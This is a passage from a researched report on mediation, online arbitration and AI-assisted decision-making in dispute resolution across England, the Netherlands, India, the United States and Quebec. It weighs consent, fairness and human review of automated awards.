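It is less clear what the parties must do during the appointment. Under the plan the ministry announced in 2023, attendance alone would satisfy the requirement, and mediators would not be asked whether the parties had engaged properly, according to Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan*. In March 2026, however, Sackman told Parliament that judges can sanction a party who "fails to engage appropriately" (*Small Claims*, 2026). Fuller and colleagues know of courts that have ordered claimants to explain a failure to engage, though none of those cases had reached trial by late April.

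This matters for someone who thinks she owes nothing. If the customer answers the telephone, says that she had moved out and refuses to bargain, she has attended. She may still offer £200 because she fears that a judge will punish her for not engaging. Because the calls are confidential, a judge would also find it hard to learn what she had done.

Consent also depends on understanding. *HMCTS review of the small claims mediation service*, an article on the self-help website Small Claims Court Genie, reports that mediators in the earlier voluntary scheme said participants often did not really understand what mediation was or what would happen during the appointment. Compulsory mediation includes people who would never have chosen it, and they may well understand it less. HMCTS does send the parties information about the process beforehand, which should help those who read it.

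Fuller and colleagues see an advantage in having a mediator tell claimants without lawyers what they need to prove. The guidance is free, comes from someone with no stake in the result, and may stop a person from taking a hopeless claim to a hearing. But a claimant with a good case could mistake a list of missing documents for a prediction that she will lose, and settle for too little. The firm represents the other side, so it is not in the best position to notice this.

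An earlier pilot in housing cases provides more direct evidence of poor settlements. Local Government Lawyer's *Report reveals low take up of housing mediation scheme* describes a review in which some people questioned thought the agreements did not always match what the law required. The mediators did not know housing law in much detail. The review reports opinions rather than a rate of bad agreements, and housing law is harder than the law on most unpaid bills. Still, the review suggests that a mediator can help two people agree to terms that a judge would not have ordered.

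### Connecting the services people use before court

Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the senior judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales. In *The Digital Justice System*, Vos (2025) roughly estimated that there are 15 million civil, family and tribunal disputes a year, for which the country has about 1,800 full-time judges. He described courts as "really the last resort".

The Digital Justice System is Vos's plan for the other disputes. It would be a network of existing services rather than a single government website, and would include ombudsman schemes, mediation and arbitration portals, and advice sites such as Citizens Advice. A service that could not help someone would direct them to one that could. If they still ended up in court, the information they had entered would go with them. Vos says research shows that people's biggest difficulty is finding the right service,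 and he expects AI to help diagnose their problems and direct them.

One existing service, the Official Injury Claim portal, handles personal injury claims. Vos says it deals with hundreds of thousands a year, so it could provide a lot of evidence on whether people settle fairly online. But the number of claims alone does not show whether an injured person without a lawyer accepts less from an insurer than a court would have awarded.

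Parliament has given the plan some legal force. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025) explains that the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows rules that let a court consider what a party did, or failed to do, on an online dispute resolution service. Such a rule could make a private platform almost compulsory. The electricity customer could ignore the company's preferred website, but a judge might later hold that against her.

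### What the Online Procedure Rule Committee has done

The committee that could write such a rule consists of three senior judges and three experts, and Vos chairs it. It has so far preferred guidance for services outside court. Its 2025 consultation proposed that providers be impartial, publish information about how they use and test AI, and protect vulnerable users from imbalances of power. It also proposed that decisions "with legal consequence" always involve human oversight and the option of human review.

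This last standard might not cover software that only suggests a settlement. A suggested £450 has no legal consequence until both sides accept it, and by then the customer has given up her defense. The committee also acknowledged that it cannot currently enforce its standards against private providers, although it expected them to lead in developing these services. It may later make compliance a condition of access to the courts' data systems or of a place on official lists.

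Progress has been slow. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 17 November 2025* (2025) record a pause in the work on pre-court services "until the new year due to resourcing constraints". The committee had planned to respond to its consultation in early 2026, but had not done so when it published its *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026) at the end of July. The statement made a voluntary code of practice the immediate priority.

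| Work | Stage | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Core Online Procedure Rules | In force from September 7, 2026 | Courts, tribunals and parties in online proceedings |
| Rules for possession claims, in which owners seek to recover property | Planned for later in 2026 | Courts and parties in those claims |
| Code of practice, including standards for AI | In preparation in July 2026 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
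| Model for pre-court services | Draft published in July 2025 | Nobody, because it is guidance |

The binding rules therefore apply inside the courts, where people already have most of the seven safeguards. Providers outside the courts, where safeguards are weaker, may ignore the committee's standards.

The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 27 April 2026* (2026) show that the committee chose the phrase "resolved using digital means" over "resolved by digital means" to avoid suggesting that technology, rather than judges, resolves disputes. The 2022 act also requires a non-electronic route for people without lawyers, and the committee agreed that people who use paper forms should not be at a disadvantage.

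The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 9 June 2025* (2025) record one member's objection to extending private services to some kinds of dispute. Lord Justice Edis, then acting head of the tribunals, warned that online dispute resolution by a third party is "not likely to be appropriate" for disputes between individuals and the state. He said most tribunals hear such disputes, apart from the employment and property tribunals. These disputes include asylum appeals, in which a private mediator cannot arrange a compromise because a person is either entitled to asylum or not.

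### Vos's argument for machine decisions

Vos expects AI to bring the courts more work. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026), he argued that the cost and scarcity of lawyers used to limit the number of claims, but a chatbot can now turn a mass of documents into an arguable claim for free. By August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he said people were already bringing more cases. He welcomed this as better access to justice, though he accepted that courts would need AI to process the extra cases.

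Vos thinks courts cannot put as much effort into the smallest disputes as the largest, and that most people accept a rougher solution to a dispute about £50 than to one about millions. He also expects software to become at least as reliable as judges on routine questions, and much cheaper. In *What a difference a year makes*, he gave the example of injury damages: an AI could assess them from past cases in a couple of minutes, while people might wait two years for a judge's decision, so many would choose the AI. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicted that courts would at first use such programs only if the parties agreed, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic".

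His conditions for this have changed. Legal Futures' *Vos* reports an earlier lecture in which he said the public would trust AI decisions if people could ultimately question them before a human judge. In his 2026 speeches, he put more weight on consent. In February, he said people have a fundamental right to have a human determine the final outcome, at least if they have not accepted another method in advance. In August, he opposed machine-made judicial decisions without the parties' fully informed consent and said replacing human judges in court would require legislation. He left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. He also doubts that a machine can be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

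A right to appeal to a judge would protect the electricity customer better than consent, because it would still help a customer who had clicked "agree" without reading. Resnik showed that millions of Americans accepted arbitration in advance through phone contracts, often without knowing it. If people come to accept machine decisions automatically, it will be hard to call their consent fully informed. Vos acknowledged part of this danger in his April speech, when he warned that courts under pressure from large caseloads may adopt machine decisions without properly considering whether they suit the cases.

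Human review may not be enough either. Vos said that a judge given 1,000 decisions to check will inevitably approve the machine's recommendations because of economic and time pressures. A court could then describe every decision as human even though a machine had made nearly all of them.

Vos's main evidence that people accept machine decisions is eBay, which he says handles 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human intervention. This shows that automated resolution can work at that scale. It is weaker evidence that people like the results, because a buyer with a complaint will naturally use the process eBay provides.

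### Briggs and the human judge

Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, agrees with much of this forecast. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. He doubted the government would pay for enough judges to hear them. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but the pandemic wiped it out, and government funding will probably go to the criminal courts' backlog first. He also rejected raising court fees to hold back claims. AI that summarizes files and helps with research would speed up the work, but not by nearly enough, so the pressure to let AI decide cases will grow.

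Briggs called this "the democratic question" and said that the public, rather than judges, should decide how much human judging it wants, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. Vos also wants a public debate and legislation, but his scheme would leave much of the choice to the parties in each case. The difference matters when one party is a company that can write the choice into its contracts.

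Briggs guessed that the average taxpayer might let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, their home or their access to their children, or could ruin them financially. This test depends on how losing would affect someone, which the size of the claim does not always show. A £900 judgment could put a tenant's home at risk if she is already behind on her rent.

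He also said that human judges dispense "justice, equity and mercy", and thought they were better than robots at the last two at least. He thought they also reasoned better, but conceded that this may change. His argument about loyalty does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Judges swear an oath to act without fear or favor, and lawyers work under professional rules. The few large companies that own the AI platforms are mostly American and owe no such loyalty to the United Kingdom. One company could end up supplying both the chatbot that drafts a claim and the software that decides it.

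Briggs was also uneasy about keeping judges only as reviewers. He asked whether litigants would be getting the human judge they expect if an AI system planned the decision and wrote the first draft. He also wondered whether judges who mostly review drafts would keep their skills. A judge who rarely works through a case from the beginning may become worse at spotting a bad draft, so human review could gradually weaken even if judges had plenty of time for each case.

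### Whether small claimants care about the result

In the lecture that Legal Futures reported, Vos said parties to small claims often want a quick, free resolution "without much caring whether the outcome is robust and dependable". Neither he nor Briggs cited a survey on this, and Briggs said his guess came from discussions during a review he completed in 2016.

There are good reasons to doubt Vos's claim. The limit for a small claim is generally £10,000, 200 times the £50 in his example. By the ministry's estimate, businesses make up 58 percent of the parties to small claims. A company with thousands of unpaid bills can treat some wrong results as a predictable cost, but an individual in her only court case cannot spread the loss across many cases. The mediation figures also fit poorly with the idea that people mainly want speed. In about 65 percent of appointments, the parties passed up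 the chance to end the case that day. Some surely had unreasonable opponents, but many must have cared about the terms.

Vos is right that delay hurts people too. A claimant who needs the £900 she is owed to pay her rent may care a great deal about the result and still prefer a good machine decision this week to a judge's decision next year. A scheme that offered her a fast decision, and then a judge if she disagreed, would answer most of the objection.

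### An experiment on AI advice in unequal disputes

If people continue to handle disputes with advice from AI, it matters a lot how that advice affects them. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 real disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform similar to Yelp. Each dispute included a consumer's review and a merchant's reply. The platform's moderators had sided with the consumer in half of the disputes and with the merchant in the other half.

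The researchers then made altered versions of each dispute. Most versions added a single cue of power to one side's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules, without changing the basic facts. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half worked alone, and the other half saw advice that they believed came from AI. The researchers had actually written this advice, based on the platform moderators' verdicts and reasons.

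Participants working alone leaned toward the merchant when they saw any of five cues. Advice weakened four of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another.

| Cue in one side's statement | Effect without advice | Effect with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of consequences | Favored the merchant | Weaker |
| Offer of or request for compensation | Favored the merchant | Weaker |
| Greater length | Favored the merchant | Weaker |
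| Technical language | Favored the merchant | No longer statistically significant |
| Reference to platform rules | Favored the merchant | Stronger |
| Link to an outside source | Not statistically significant | Favored the merchant |

The same words often helped the merchant and hurt the consumer. One participant saw a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, while another dismissed a consumer's request for a discount as unreasonable. Advice seemed to help by drawing attention back to the main points of the dispute. It helped consumers most when it explained what was wrong with the merchant's case.

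The new bias is more worrying. One participant trusted the links that the researchers had inserted more "given the verification by AI", although the links were empty and nobody had verified anything. Participants with advice also gave more weight to a merchant's claim about the rules, and their support for merchants in those disputes was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the group working alone.

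The size of these effects is uncertain. The study was small, and Li and colleagues report the same test statistic for three different results, in one case with a stated probability that does not match it. They also count four biases as reduced and a fifth as eliminated, but name only four that improved in their detailed results. Meituan, which owns Dianping, helped fund the work and employs three of the researchers.

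The design probably also made the advice look better than real AI advice would. The researchers based the advice on the original disputes and kept the same verdict after they added a cue, so the cue could not affect the advice. A threat or a long explanation might bias a language model that read the altered dispute, and the model could pass that bias on to the person it advised.

The results apply only partly to mediation. The participants were all in China, with an average age of 26, and they read short complaints about restaurants and hotels instead of speaking to the people involved. They also decided which side was more credible, which is closer to the work of a judge reviewing an AI draft than to that of a mediator, who cannot impose a result. But mediators also assess credibility when they tell a claimant what she still has to prove. If an AI assistant repeated the electricity company's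 reference to its terms and conditions, a mediator might treat the point as settled and press the customer to pay, even if the terms did not cover bills after she had moved out.

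## Debt collection by online arbitration in the Netherlands and India

The Dutch company e-Court offered creditors online arbitration, which is more final than England's telephone mediation. Health insurers used it to collect overdue payments from customers, and journalists called it the "robot judge". Lenders in India also send large numbers of small debts to online arbitration.

### From an unpaid bill to an award

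Dutch residents must have basic health insurance, and by the start of 2018 nearly every insurer's standard terms allowed arbitration at a company called e-Court. The company put the share of insurers at 94 percent, according to *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk (beiden SP)* (Van Nispen, Van Dijk and Dekker, 2018), a written exchange between two members of parliament and the minister for legal protection. In 2013, the government had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that arbitration requires both parties' consent, but that a clause in standard terms can count as consent.

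Under Dutch law, after a company invokes the arbitration clause in writing, the customer must have at least a month to choose a state court instead. If she does nothing, the clause binds her.

An insurer usually sent e-Court its unpaid claims in batches. A bailiff, who in the Netherlands both serves legal papers and collects debts, summoned each debtor and submitted the case as structured data. The system then generated messages to both sides and tracked the deadlines. The debtor could reply online or ask the bailiff for a payment plan. If a month passed without a settlement or a request for a state court, an arbitrator issued an award. The insurer then needed a judge's permission to seize wages or property. The judge briefly checked for serious defects, such as an arbitrator who was not impartial.

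Despite the nickname, this was rule-based automation, and e-Court was using it years before generative AI became widely available.

### What the 2018 investigations found

In January 2018, the investigative journalism platform Investico published its findings on e-Court in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*. The television program *Nieuwsuur* and an organization of social advisers who help people with debts also criticized the company. Van Nispen and Van Dijk put many of the allegations to the minister, Sander Dekker.

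In the most serious allegation, the two members of parliament cited an e-Court arbitrator who had said that he did not check whether the documents were right, never spoke to the parties and signed awards without looking at them. Dekker did not comment on this account but called fully automated decisions a matter of concern. If the account is accurate, no human reviewed e-Court's decisions in practice, even though an arbitrator was formally responsible for them.

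Another allegation was that arbitration had begun before the debtor's month to choose a court was over. In one reported case, the debtor owed €133 for the bailiff's summons after two weeks, and the arbitration began after three. Dekker said this would breach the clause. E-Court replied that its software made an early start impossible. Dekker passed on both accounts without deciding which was right.

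The €133 fee was questionable even when the timing was correct. Dekker (2018), in *E-Court*, a letter to parliament, wrote that no law gives bailiffs the task of summoning people to private arbitration. They may do it, but in his view they may not charge the debtor for it. If he is right, many people with small debts paid a fee they did not owe. Few of them would have had reason to go to court over €133, so such a mistake could continue for years.

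Dekker also noted that only the insurers could bring cases. A customer whose insurer had wrongly refused to reimburse her could not use e-Court to claim the money. Customers therefore could not make claims with the convenience and low cost that e-Court advertised.

Bauw, a law professor, concluded that e-Court violated the right to a fair trial because it lacked transparency and depended financially on insurers and other creditors. E-Court denied that it depended on the insurers. It said that its summonses made clear that it was not a state court, that each file named the arbitrator and that its awards were on its website. *The robot judge of e-Court* (de Ruiter, 2018), a report of a debate at the University of Amsterdam, instead describes the awards as unpublished and the arbitrators as anonymous. According to the same report, e-Court thought that judges criticized it because they feared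 competition.

Years earlier, Nakad, speaking for e-Court, had told the Dutch legal news site Advocatie that a contract secured the independence of e-Court's decision-makers, as a statute does for judges. She doubted that the difference mattered. The difference matters because a contract can forbid an insurer to interfere in a case but cannot easily stop the insurer from taking its next 10,000 cases elsewhere.

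### How the courts responded

Judges disagreed about how closely to examine e-Court's awards. Most requests for permission to enforce them went to the district court of Overijssel. Van Nispen and Van Dijk asked whether its Almelo location was approving awards after only a quick check, contrary to national guidance. Dekker answered that the guidance did not bind individual judges, but he thought it undesirable for them to check awards differently. The judiciary planned to submit one e-Court award as a test case so that the Supreme Court could decide how thorough the check should be.

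E-Court had stopped handling cases by September 2018 while it waited for that decision. In October, Dekker responded to further criticism from lawyers after the publication of a book about the company (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2018).

A stricter check would have helped only the debtors whose cases reached a judge. Rechtspraak's *Incassozaken* (2018), a report by the Dutch judiciary on debt collection, found that bailiffs increasingly did not ask a judge for permission to enforce awards, because the court fee was too high for a small debt. Many debtors, perhaps most, paid after the bailiff visited. Debtors who did not know that an award was unenforceable without a judge's permission had little reason to wait for that permission before paying.

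### Why creditors left the courts

The Dutch judges who handle claims of up to €25,000 received about 575,000 civil cases in 2011 and 353,000 in 2017. Most of these cases are about unpaid debts. Bailiffs estimated that creditors took 62,101 claims of up to €500 to e-Court in 2017. Even if all of those claims would otherwise have gone to court, they would account for little more than a quarter of the decline.

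Court fees seem to have mattered more. The government changed them in late 2010 and again in 2011, and average fees in commercial cases rose by 43 percent after inflation between 2009 and 2012. Researchers linked the increase to a fall of about 20 percent in new cases. The state also charged more for these cases than it paid the courts to handle them. Rechtspraak calculated that the 2017 caseload brought in about €91 million in fees, compared with about €54 million in ministry funding.

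| | Claims up to €500 | Claims from €500 to €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Court fee for a company | €119 | €476 |
| E-Court fee, including tax | €102.85 | €102.85 |
| E-Court fee for an appeal, including tax | €356.95 | €598.95 |

For a €900 electricity bill, e-Court saved €373 in fees, which could also benefit the debtor because the loser normally pays the winner's costs. But most Dutch claims are for less than €500, and for those e-Court saved only €16. It was also no faster than the courts, which issued default judgments an average of 19 days after the first court date, while e-Court promised an award within eight weeks.

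The Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak) concluded that creditors with claims under €500 were mistaken about the courts' cost and speed. That cannot be the whole explanation, since bailiffs file such claims professionally and knew the fees. They told the judiciary that they liked e-Court's digital system, its plain language and the one-month period for arranging payment plans. Creditors could also combine similar cases to reduce the fee further. The judiciary suspected that the bailiffs' own commercial interests also played a part.

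Automation let a private provider process tens of thousands of small claims for a flat fee, but it did not start the movement out of court. The courts had offered bailiffs a digital filing system since 2014, but only a few firms used it. The system accepted only one type of claim, and debtors could not use it to reply.

### Whether a judge protects people who do not answer

Defenders of e-Court had a good reply to much of this criticism. Debtors who ignore a claim also lose by default in court, so it may matter little to them whether a judge or an arbitrator issues the decision.

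Dutch judges must check consumer claims for unfair contract terms and excessive collection costs even if the consumer does not respond. Research by the law professor Xandra Kramer, which Rechtspraak cites, found that judges wholly or partly refused the claim in 25 percent of default cases in 2011. Dutch debtors therefore got some protection in court without doing anything, unlike the many Americans whose debt cases end without anyone examining the claim. The law required e-Court's arbitrators to make the same checks, but Dekker did not know to what extent they did.

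The 25 percent figure predates most of e-Court's work, and it does not separate claims that a judge threw out from claims that a judge reduced by €20. The higher court fee can also cancel the benefit of a judge's check. Dutch law now caps collection costs on a €900 debt at 15 percent, or €135. If a judge struck out all €135 but allowed the rest of the claim, the higher fee would still leave the debtor €238 worse off than at e-Court. With a debt of €300, the extra fee is only €16, and a judge's check is much more likely to be worth having.

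E-Court may also have persuaded more people to respond. Large creditors told the judiciary that e-Court's default rate was around 33 percent, against 71 percent in the courts in 2017. They said that email and WhatsApp helped them reach debtors who had not responded before. The difference is large if the two figures measure the same thing, but the creditors had an interest in the comparison and the judiciary did not publish how they calculated the figures. A debtor who agreed to pay in installments during the first month might count as a success at e-Court even if part of the debt was invalid.

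Rechtspraak also pointed out that the bailiffs, not e-Court, made these contacts. Bailiffs could do the same before a court case, and the court refunds its whole fee if the creditor withdraws the claim before the first court date. The higher response rate, if real, is therefore an argument for better messages and payment plans, but a weak one for replacing the judge.

### Lenders and their arbitrators in India

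Indian loan contracts have often let the lender choose the arbitrator. This can harm borrowers even if every arbitrator tries to be fair. A lender with 10,000 unpaid loans might use ten arbitrators, five of whom reduce excessive interest in 30 percent of their cases and five in only 5 percent. The lender can send its next 10,000 cases to the second group, and the average borrower will do worse even though nobody was bribed or instructed. An individual borrower cannot detect this, because she sees only her own award.

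Indian law has become strict about such appointments. Since 2015, the Arbitration and Conciliation Act has barred people with certain ties to a party from acting as arbitrator. The parties can waive this rule only by an express written agreement made after the dispute arises. In *Perkins Eastman v HSCC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone with an interest in the outcome cannot appoint the sole arbitrator either. In *Bharat Broadband v United Telecoms* (2019), it held that taking part in the arbitration is not an express waiver.

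A five-judge bench went further in November 2024, in *Central Organisation for Railway Electrification v ECI-SPIC-SMO-MCML*. It held that the parties must be treated equally when appointing arbitrators, and that a clause letting one side choose a sole arbitrator raises justifiable doubts about independence. These Supreme Court cases were between businesses or public bodies and their contractors, but High Courts have applied the same principle to lenders. In 2023, the Delhi High Court refused to let Kotak Mahindra Bank enforce an award against a borrower because the bank had appointed the arbitrator, and the Calcutta High Court refused enforcement to the finance company Cholamandalam for the same reason.

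The Indian rule protects silent borrowers better than the Dutch one, under which a month of silence completed the debtor's consent to arbitration. Silence in India does not validate a lender's one-sided appointment of the arbitrator, so a borrower who ignored every message may still benefit when the lender asks a court to enforce the award. But the protection again depends on the case reaching a court. A borrower who receives an official-looking award on her phone may pay at once, without any judge checking who chose the arbitrator.

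A lender can also let an online platform appoint the arbitrator, but the lender may still pick the platform and provide most of the platform's income. The Dutch insurers were in much the same position, since they chose e-Court and e-Court appointed the arbitrators. A rule on appointments does not fully solve this problem unless it also covers who selects and pays the platform. Assigning arbitrators at random from a large panel would help, as would publishing how often each arbitrator reduces or rejects a lender's claims.

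### What AI adds, and what India's draft rules cover

Much of the work in a bulk debt arbitration needs no AI. Ordinary software can turn a loan record into a claim, send a notice, schedule a video hearing and fill in a template. AI has a role in advising the parties on a settlement. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes the Indian platform Sama as analyzing case data, predicting outcomes and suggesting resolutions. The paper mentions Sama only in passing and gives no figures on the accuracy of its predictions.

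Predictions could be misleading in debt cases even if they were accurate on average. If most past borrowers did not respond, lenders will have won most of the cases on record. A program that learned from those cases might tell a borrower with a good defense that she will probably lose, even though the earlier borrowers lost because they did not respond. She might then accept a poor settlement, and her case would never show that the prediction was wrong.

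The Supreme Court of India published 57 draft regulations on AI in courts on June 3, 2026. They require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", with a human decision-maker accountable for the result. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* argues that arbitration should not adopt them wholesale, because a court is a single public institution, while lawyers, arbitrators and arbitration providers use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The draft does little to regulate how parties and their lawyers use AI, apart from requiring disclosure when someone submits AI output as evidence. Confidentiality makes this gap more serious in arbitration, because misuse may never become public.

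The blog also cites a 2025 survey on international arbitration by the law firm White & Case, in which 77 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI help in calculating damages, costs and interest, and 66 percent supported its use to summarize the parties' arguments. The respondents' work has little in common with a dispute over a small loan, but the difference between calculating and summarizing matters there too. Calculating what a borrower owes is mostly arithmetic, but deciding whether she received the notice or whether the interest rate was lawful is not. Omitting her one sentence about a missed payment from a summary could decide the case.

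Even if the draft applied to arbitration, it would not fix two of the problems at e-Court. Rules written for AI might not cover template software, even though it can produce awards that nobody reads. And a human arbitrator who is fully accountable for an award can still owe the appointment to the lender.

### What counts as consent

Both countries' systems are based on the idea that the debtor agreed to arbitrate. A signed contract is weak evidence of this, because the debtor may not know that the arbitration clause exists, may not understand that it prevents her from going to court, or may understand it but have no workable alternative.

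Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences*, showed 668 American consumers a typical credit card contract and tested their understanding of it. The contract had an arbitration clause, printed partly in bold and capital letters, that ruled out class actions. Only 43 percent recognized that the contract required arbitration. Of those, 61 percent thought a consumer could still take a dispute to court if it was too large for small claims court. Fewer than 9 percent of all participants knew both that the contract had an arbitration clause and that the clause would keep them out of court.

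The participants had no money at stake, so they may have read less carefully than someone with a real dispute. But the researchers showed them the contract and asked about it, which rarely happens when people open an account. Sommers (2024), in *What Do Consumers Understand About Predispute Arbitration Agreements?*, asked 1,071 American adults about their own lives and found little sign of improvement. More than 97 percent had opened an account with a company that requires arbitration. Among those who believed they had never agreed to arbitrate, over 99 percent probably had. This was a new survey, not an exact replication, but it supports the same conclusion as the first.

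Hardly anyone used the month that Dutch debtors had to opt for a state court, though it looks like a sensible answer to these findings because it offers the choice again when a real dispute has arisen. At the Amsterdam debate, Tim Staal, one of the journalists who had investigated e-Court, said that only six people had ever opted for a state court. By Investico's count, health insurers brought about 20,000 cases to e-Court in 2017 alone. Staal saw the low number of opt-outs as a sign that people did not realize they had a choice, or that an arbitrator is not a judge. The father of one young debtor told *De Groene Amsterdammer* that he could not tell from the letter that his son could still get out of the arbitration.

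A well-informed debtor might also have stayed at e-Court, so the six do not prove that everyone else was confused. Someone who owed the money and could not pay it had nothing to gain from a different forum, and on a €900 debt she risked a fee €373 higher if she chose the court and lost. According to de Ruiter, speakers at the debate put the court fee at €482 for claims under €500. This seems wrong, because a company paid €119 at that level and €476 only above it. But the speakers were right that cost can make a free choice meaningless, and a clearer letter would not fix that.

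The debtor also had little choice when she bought the policy, because she had to have insurance and 94 percent of insurers used the clause. Dekker pointed out that customers could instead take a dispute to an independent complaints body for health insurance, which was a real alternative for those who knew about it. India's rule on one-sided appointments is stricter, because the borrower must agree in writing after the dispute has begun. Even this consent can become a formality if the lender sends the borrower a link and she taps "accept" in the hope that the collection calls will stop.

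## Awards drafted by AI in North American arbitration

Generative AI can do much more of an arbitrator's work than E-Court's rule-based software could, because it can write reasons for deciding a case either way. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association, the provider that AT&T named in its contracts, now offers a service in which AI drafts the award if both sides agree. In Quebec, an arbitrator apparently relied on AI without such an agreement, and a court annulled his award in April 2026.

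### From submissions to a signed award

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained the tool on the association's construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples. *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, puts the training material at more than 1,500 cases.

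A subcontractor who says that a builder owes him $40,000 for extra work would upload a position statement, his evidence and the legal authorities he relies on. The builder would do the same. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what happens next:

| Stage | What the AI writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who can correct them |
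| Case overview | Summaries of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Key issues | A summary and then an analysis of each issue | The arbitrator alone |
| Award | A proposed award | The arbitrator alone, who revises, signs and issues it |

Under this procedure, the AI chooses the issues, analyzes them and proposes a result before the arbitrator writes anything, though the association stresses that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of the software's output, and cites behavioral research suggesting that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. She adds that a tool trained on past awards may repeat their tendencies. If arbitrators have usually interpreted a standard payment clause in the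 builder's favor, the draft will probably favor the builder too, and outsiders cannot easily check because most awards are confidential.

### Savings and uptake

The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and a resolution 20 to 25 percent faster than in its ordinary documents-only cases. It attributes these figures to "early results", but the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, so the figures cannot have come from completed cases. Faegre Drinker traces them to early testing. The speed figure also fits poorly with another of the association's claims. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association as saying that the tool could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40 to 50 percent if the ends of the ranges correspond.

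Even the larger saving would only reduce the cost of a $300 arbitration to $165, which is probably not enough to draw many more disputes out of court. A human arbitrator still has to read the file, so the obvious way to save more is for the arbitrator to read less of it.

Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the rule that both sides must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, either in advance or after a dispute begins. Late agreement is hard to get, since a builder who owes $40,000, for example, has little to gain from a faster decision. Most construction contracts now in dispute probably predate the tool. If one side refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. So far the AI Arbitrator has not moved any class of disputes out of court, and its first users would be companies that had already agreed to arbitrate.

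Dechert, another law firm, reported in April that the association would extend the tool to other types of dispute later in 2026 but had not specified which. In June, the association's website still offered the tool only for two-party, documents-only construction cases. According to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, Bridget Mary McCormack, the chief executive who launched the tool, was due to step down on October 2 and leave an interim head in charge.

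A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, does not require the other side's agreement. Dechert expected it in June 2026 for commercial and construction disputes. It uses the same kind of analysis to produce a nonbinding outcome from one party's submission. That outcome could persuade someone to drop a weak claim, but it could also mislead. An electricity company that entered its contract and its unpaid $900 bill might get a confident prediction that it would win, because the simulator would have no information about the customer's new lease.

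### When a contract chooses the AI

The association told Bloomberg Government that it expects the tool to be used eventually in consumer and employment disputes. Two construction companies can negotiate how to settle their disputes, and either can refuse the AI. But if agreement in advance is enough, a phone company could provide for AI-drafted awards in its standard terms, and customers would "opt in" by opening an account. Few consumers understand even an ordinary arbitration clause, so it would be hard to call this informed consent to an AI procedure.

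The association could prevent this by accepting only consent that a consumer gives after the dispute has begun, much as Indian law does for one-sided appointments. That would protect consumers but keep the number of cases low, as the construction pilot shows, so a provider that wants more cases has a reason to accept the clause.

A serious argument for extending the tool anyway is that, as Gorer notes, lower costs could make arbitration available to individuals and small businesses who would otherwise give up. Resnik's AT&T figures suggest that a great many people do give up. But the price of an arbitrator's time may not be the reason. A customer who does not know she was overcharged, or who would recover $30, gains little from a cheaper award. Gorer also warns of a two-tier system in which large cases get extensive human deliberation and small ones go to AI.

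American states have limited power to intervene. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that an outright ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law. The Supreme Court does not let states interfere with what it considers the fundamental attributes of arbitration. Horton thought a state might instead allow automated arbitration only under fairness or transparency rules. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubted that courts would enforce an award under federal law if no human had signed off on it, but her doubt does not extend to an award that a human signed after a quick look.

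### The care home and the missing cases

The Quebec dispute began with an unpaid claim for about C$1.2 million. Centre de Santé Osman, a private company, provides residential care for adults under contract with a public health authority in Montreal. It sought payment for a period when it had beds available but the authority had not yet placed anyone in them. The Quebec Superior Court sets out the facts and its ruling in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

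The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. Under a national agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association that represents such care providers, Osman or ARIHQ had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024, nearly three years later. The parties chose an arbitrator from ten listed in the agreement. In July 2025 he heard half a day of argument about the deadline, and a month later he dismissed the claim without considering whether the authority owed the money.

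Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They argued that the 90-day deadline violated public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts that change the limitation period for a lawsuit, which is three years for breach of contract. They also argued that the arbitrator had broken the agreed procedure by delegating part of the decision to generative AI.

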